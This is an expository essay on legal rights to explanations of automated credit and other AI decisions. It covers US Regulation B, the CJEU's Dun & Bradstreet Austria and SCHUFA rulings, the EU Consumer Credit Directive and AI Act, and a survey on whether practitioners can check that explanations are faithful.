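The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant. According to *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), this applies to decisions made with AI, and the reasons must be specific and accurate. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, the lender must name the principal factors that the scoring system actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repayment. Telling her only that her score was too low doesn't meet this requirement.

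The regulators' commentary on Regulation B leaves the choice of method open but names two acceptable ones. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. Take an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 65:

| Points | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 20 | 50 |
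| Average of people who just passed | 35 | 32 | 67 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 12 points behind on debt and 5 on income, so the main reason is debt. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points behind on income and 10 on debt, so the main reason is income. Both answers are accurate and acceptable. Shapley values require the same choice of baseline, and it arises here even though anyone can read the scoring system. The first comparison is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know how to pass.

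A post-hoc explanation can meet the American requirement if the factors it names actually drove the decision. Wilson describes SHAP and LIME as ways for lenders to justify approvals and refusals. But such methods can give conflicting explanations, and she cites research suggesting that providers may choose whichever one best hides a bias or wins a regulator's approval. An applicant who receives four plausible factors cannot tell whether the provider has done this.

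An independent check can't meet the requirement. If the bank replied that a second model had given the same result, she still wouldn't know which entry in her file to correct or which debt to pay off.

Banks use second models for another purpose, to review the first. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, described the practice in 2011 guidance on model risk. A bank compares its model's outputs with those of an alternative model or other data, and investigates large differences. The supervisors treated a close match as evidence in favour of the model but warned banks not to rely on it too much. That caution is justified because two models with correlated errors can agree and both be wrong, but the guidance didn't limit the correlation or require banks to measure it.

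### The European ruling on credit scores

In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right to an explanation, at least for decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Scholars had argued for years over whether it did.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman, called CK in the judgment, whom a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court noticed that the information she received, including a score, didn't fit the refusal because it showed very good credit.

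The judges held that she was entitled to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. Under this ruling, the full arithmetic for the first applicant to the lending network would probably fail as an explanation, although it is perfectly faithful.

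A counterfactual explanation might meet the legal requirement. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, as Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. For the lending network, the bank could say that it would have approved the loan at an income of just over €45,000.

But the words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a company takes a legal risk if it explains its decisions with a surrogate model. If the surrogate reaches the same decision in a different way, the principles it gives the customer aren't the ones applied to her. The ruling contains no test for how faithful an explanation must be. Günther and colleagues prove that a correct counterfactual can still be uninformative in their strict sense. To be informative, it must come with a region in which it holds, either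 around the suggested values or around the applicant's own. A bank that gives only one income figure may satisfy a court without meeting this standard.

CK also wanted to check that the explanation she received was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule. With enough comparable cases, she could have spotted a false explanation. The EU judges instead ruled that a company claiming that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the protected material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria can't exempt trade secrets in advance. This lets an outside authority check the explanation against the real procedure, but it doesn't check the credit decision itself.

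When a company makes a fully automated decision under a contract or with a person's consent, the GDPR also lets that person give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. If an employee then judges the file afresh, the person gets a second opinion. The judges treated the explanation as necessary for using these rights properly, so a company can't offer the second opinion in place of the reasons.

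These rights don't cover decisions in which a person plays a meaningful part. But a company can't always avoid them by having another firm calculate the score. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the same court held that the score itself can count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### Explanation and justification in consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has a more specific rule for loans, and national laws implementing it were due to apply from November 20, 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. As under the GDPR, she also has a separate right to give her view and ask for a review of the decision.

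Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a technical explanation shouldn't be enough to satisfy this rule. A feature attribution might show a man that his age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards his rejection. He would then know something about the model, but not whether the lender was entitled to count his age against him. Górski wants lenders to also give a legal justification, meaning reasons that would support the decision under the relevant law and social norms. The directive already offers a standard for such a justification, because it requires the assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances.

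Górski is right that a true account of a bad decision doesn't make the decision acceptable. But a justification alone could be abused, just as Luo's diabetes rules could be if someone presented them as a description of the model. A bank could refuse a man because of his age and then find a respectable reason in his bank statements. Górski's proposal includes both the faithful explanation, which the man needs to discover the real reason, and the justification, which he needs to judge whether that reason was good enough.

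In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examined whether post-hoc explanations could meet the legal definitions of discrimination in the EU. They concluded that the methods are often useful but can't be the only guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair. The Apple Card inquiry supports this, since its most informative evidence came from comparing outcomes across hundreds of thousands of applicants.

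### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the necessary technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, according to National Law Review.

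The table shows how far explanations and independent checks could help to meet four of these duties.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Post-hoc explanation | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The organization using the system must be able to interpret its output | Can help, if it is faithful | Not enough, because agreement doesn't show what the output is based on |
| A person must be able to oversee the system and override it | Can help, but may also persuade her to accept a wrong answer | Can help her notice when to intervene |
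| The system must be accurate and robust | Can help find faults, but doesn't prove accuracy | Can help, and the Act mentions backup systems as one option |
| Two people must separately confirm a match by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions | Not enough | Required |

The last duty applies to systems such as face recognition in public places, and is one of the few legal rules that explicitly require a second judgement.

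If a developer lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Some black-box systems could therefore remain outside these rules well after 2027.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the GDPR, this one also applies when a human made the final decision. An organization could describe the system's role without explaining its inner workings, but if the output was decisive,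 it would be hard to state the main elements of the decision without giving some reasons for that output.

It is unclear when this right takes practical effect. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as August 2, 2026. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86 itself, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on those rules. A court may have to decide whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

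Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that refused borrowers must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. For a woman whose mammogram received a low AI score, the evidence from the trial matters more than Article 86 or the GDPR. She would probably have no right to an explanation under either, because the scoring software is a medical device outside Annex III and a radiologist still reads her scan.

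### Whether practitioners can check an explanation

Laws that require accurate reasons assume that someone can tell accurate reasons from inaccurate ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods how they had done this:

| Answer | People out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
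| Used a quantitative measure | 12 (35.3%) |
| Didn't evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 (23.5%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (11.8%) |

Respondents could give more than one answer. The most common method tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a main difficulty for 44.1 percent of respondents, and it was no more common than trouble explaining the results to end users.

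The survey is too small and selective to describe practice in banks or hospitals. Even with a random sample of 34, a result of 44.1 percent would be compatible with a true figure of about 30 to 60 percent. The sample wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Twenty-four of the 34 worked at universities and only six in industry. Only three had used explanations to comply with regulations.

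Researchers have produced more tools for such a department than evidence about which of them work. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77 percent proposed a new method and 56 percent reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11 percent included a study with users. Such studies are more common in human-computer interaction, but the count excluded that field's conferences.

A lender can catch the worst errors in its explanations even without an agreed standard. Before telling an applicant that debt was the main reason for her refusal, it can rerun her application once with a lower debt and once with a different postcode. If the score barely changes in the first run but rises sharply in the second, the lender shouldn't send her a letter saying debt was the main reason.
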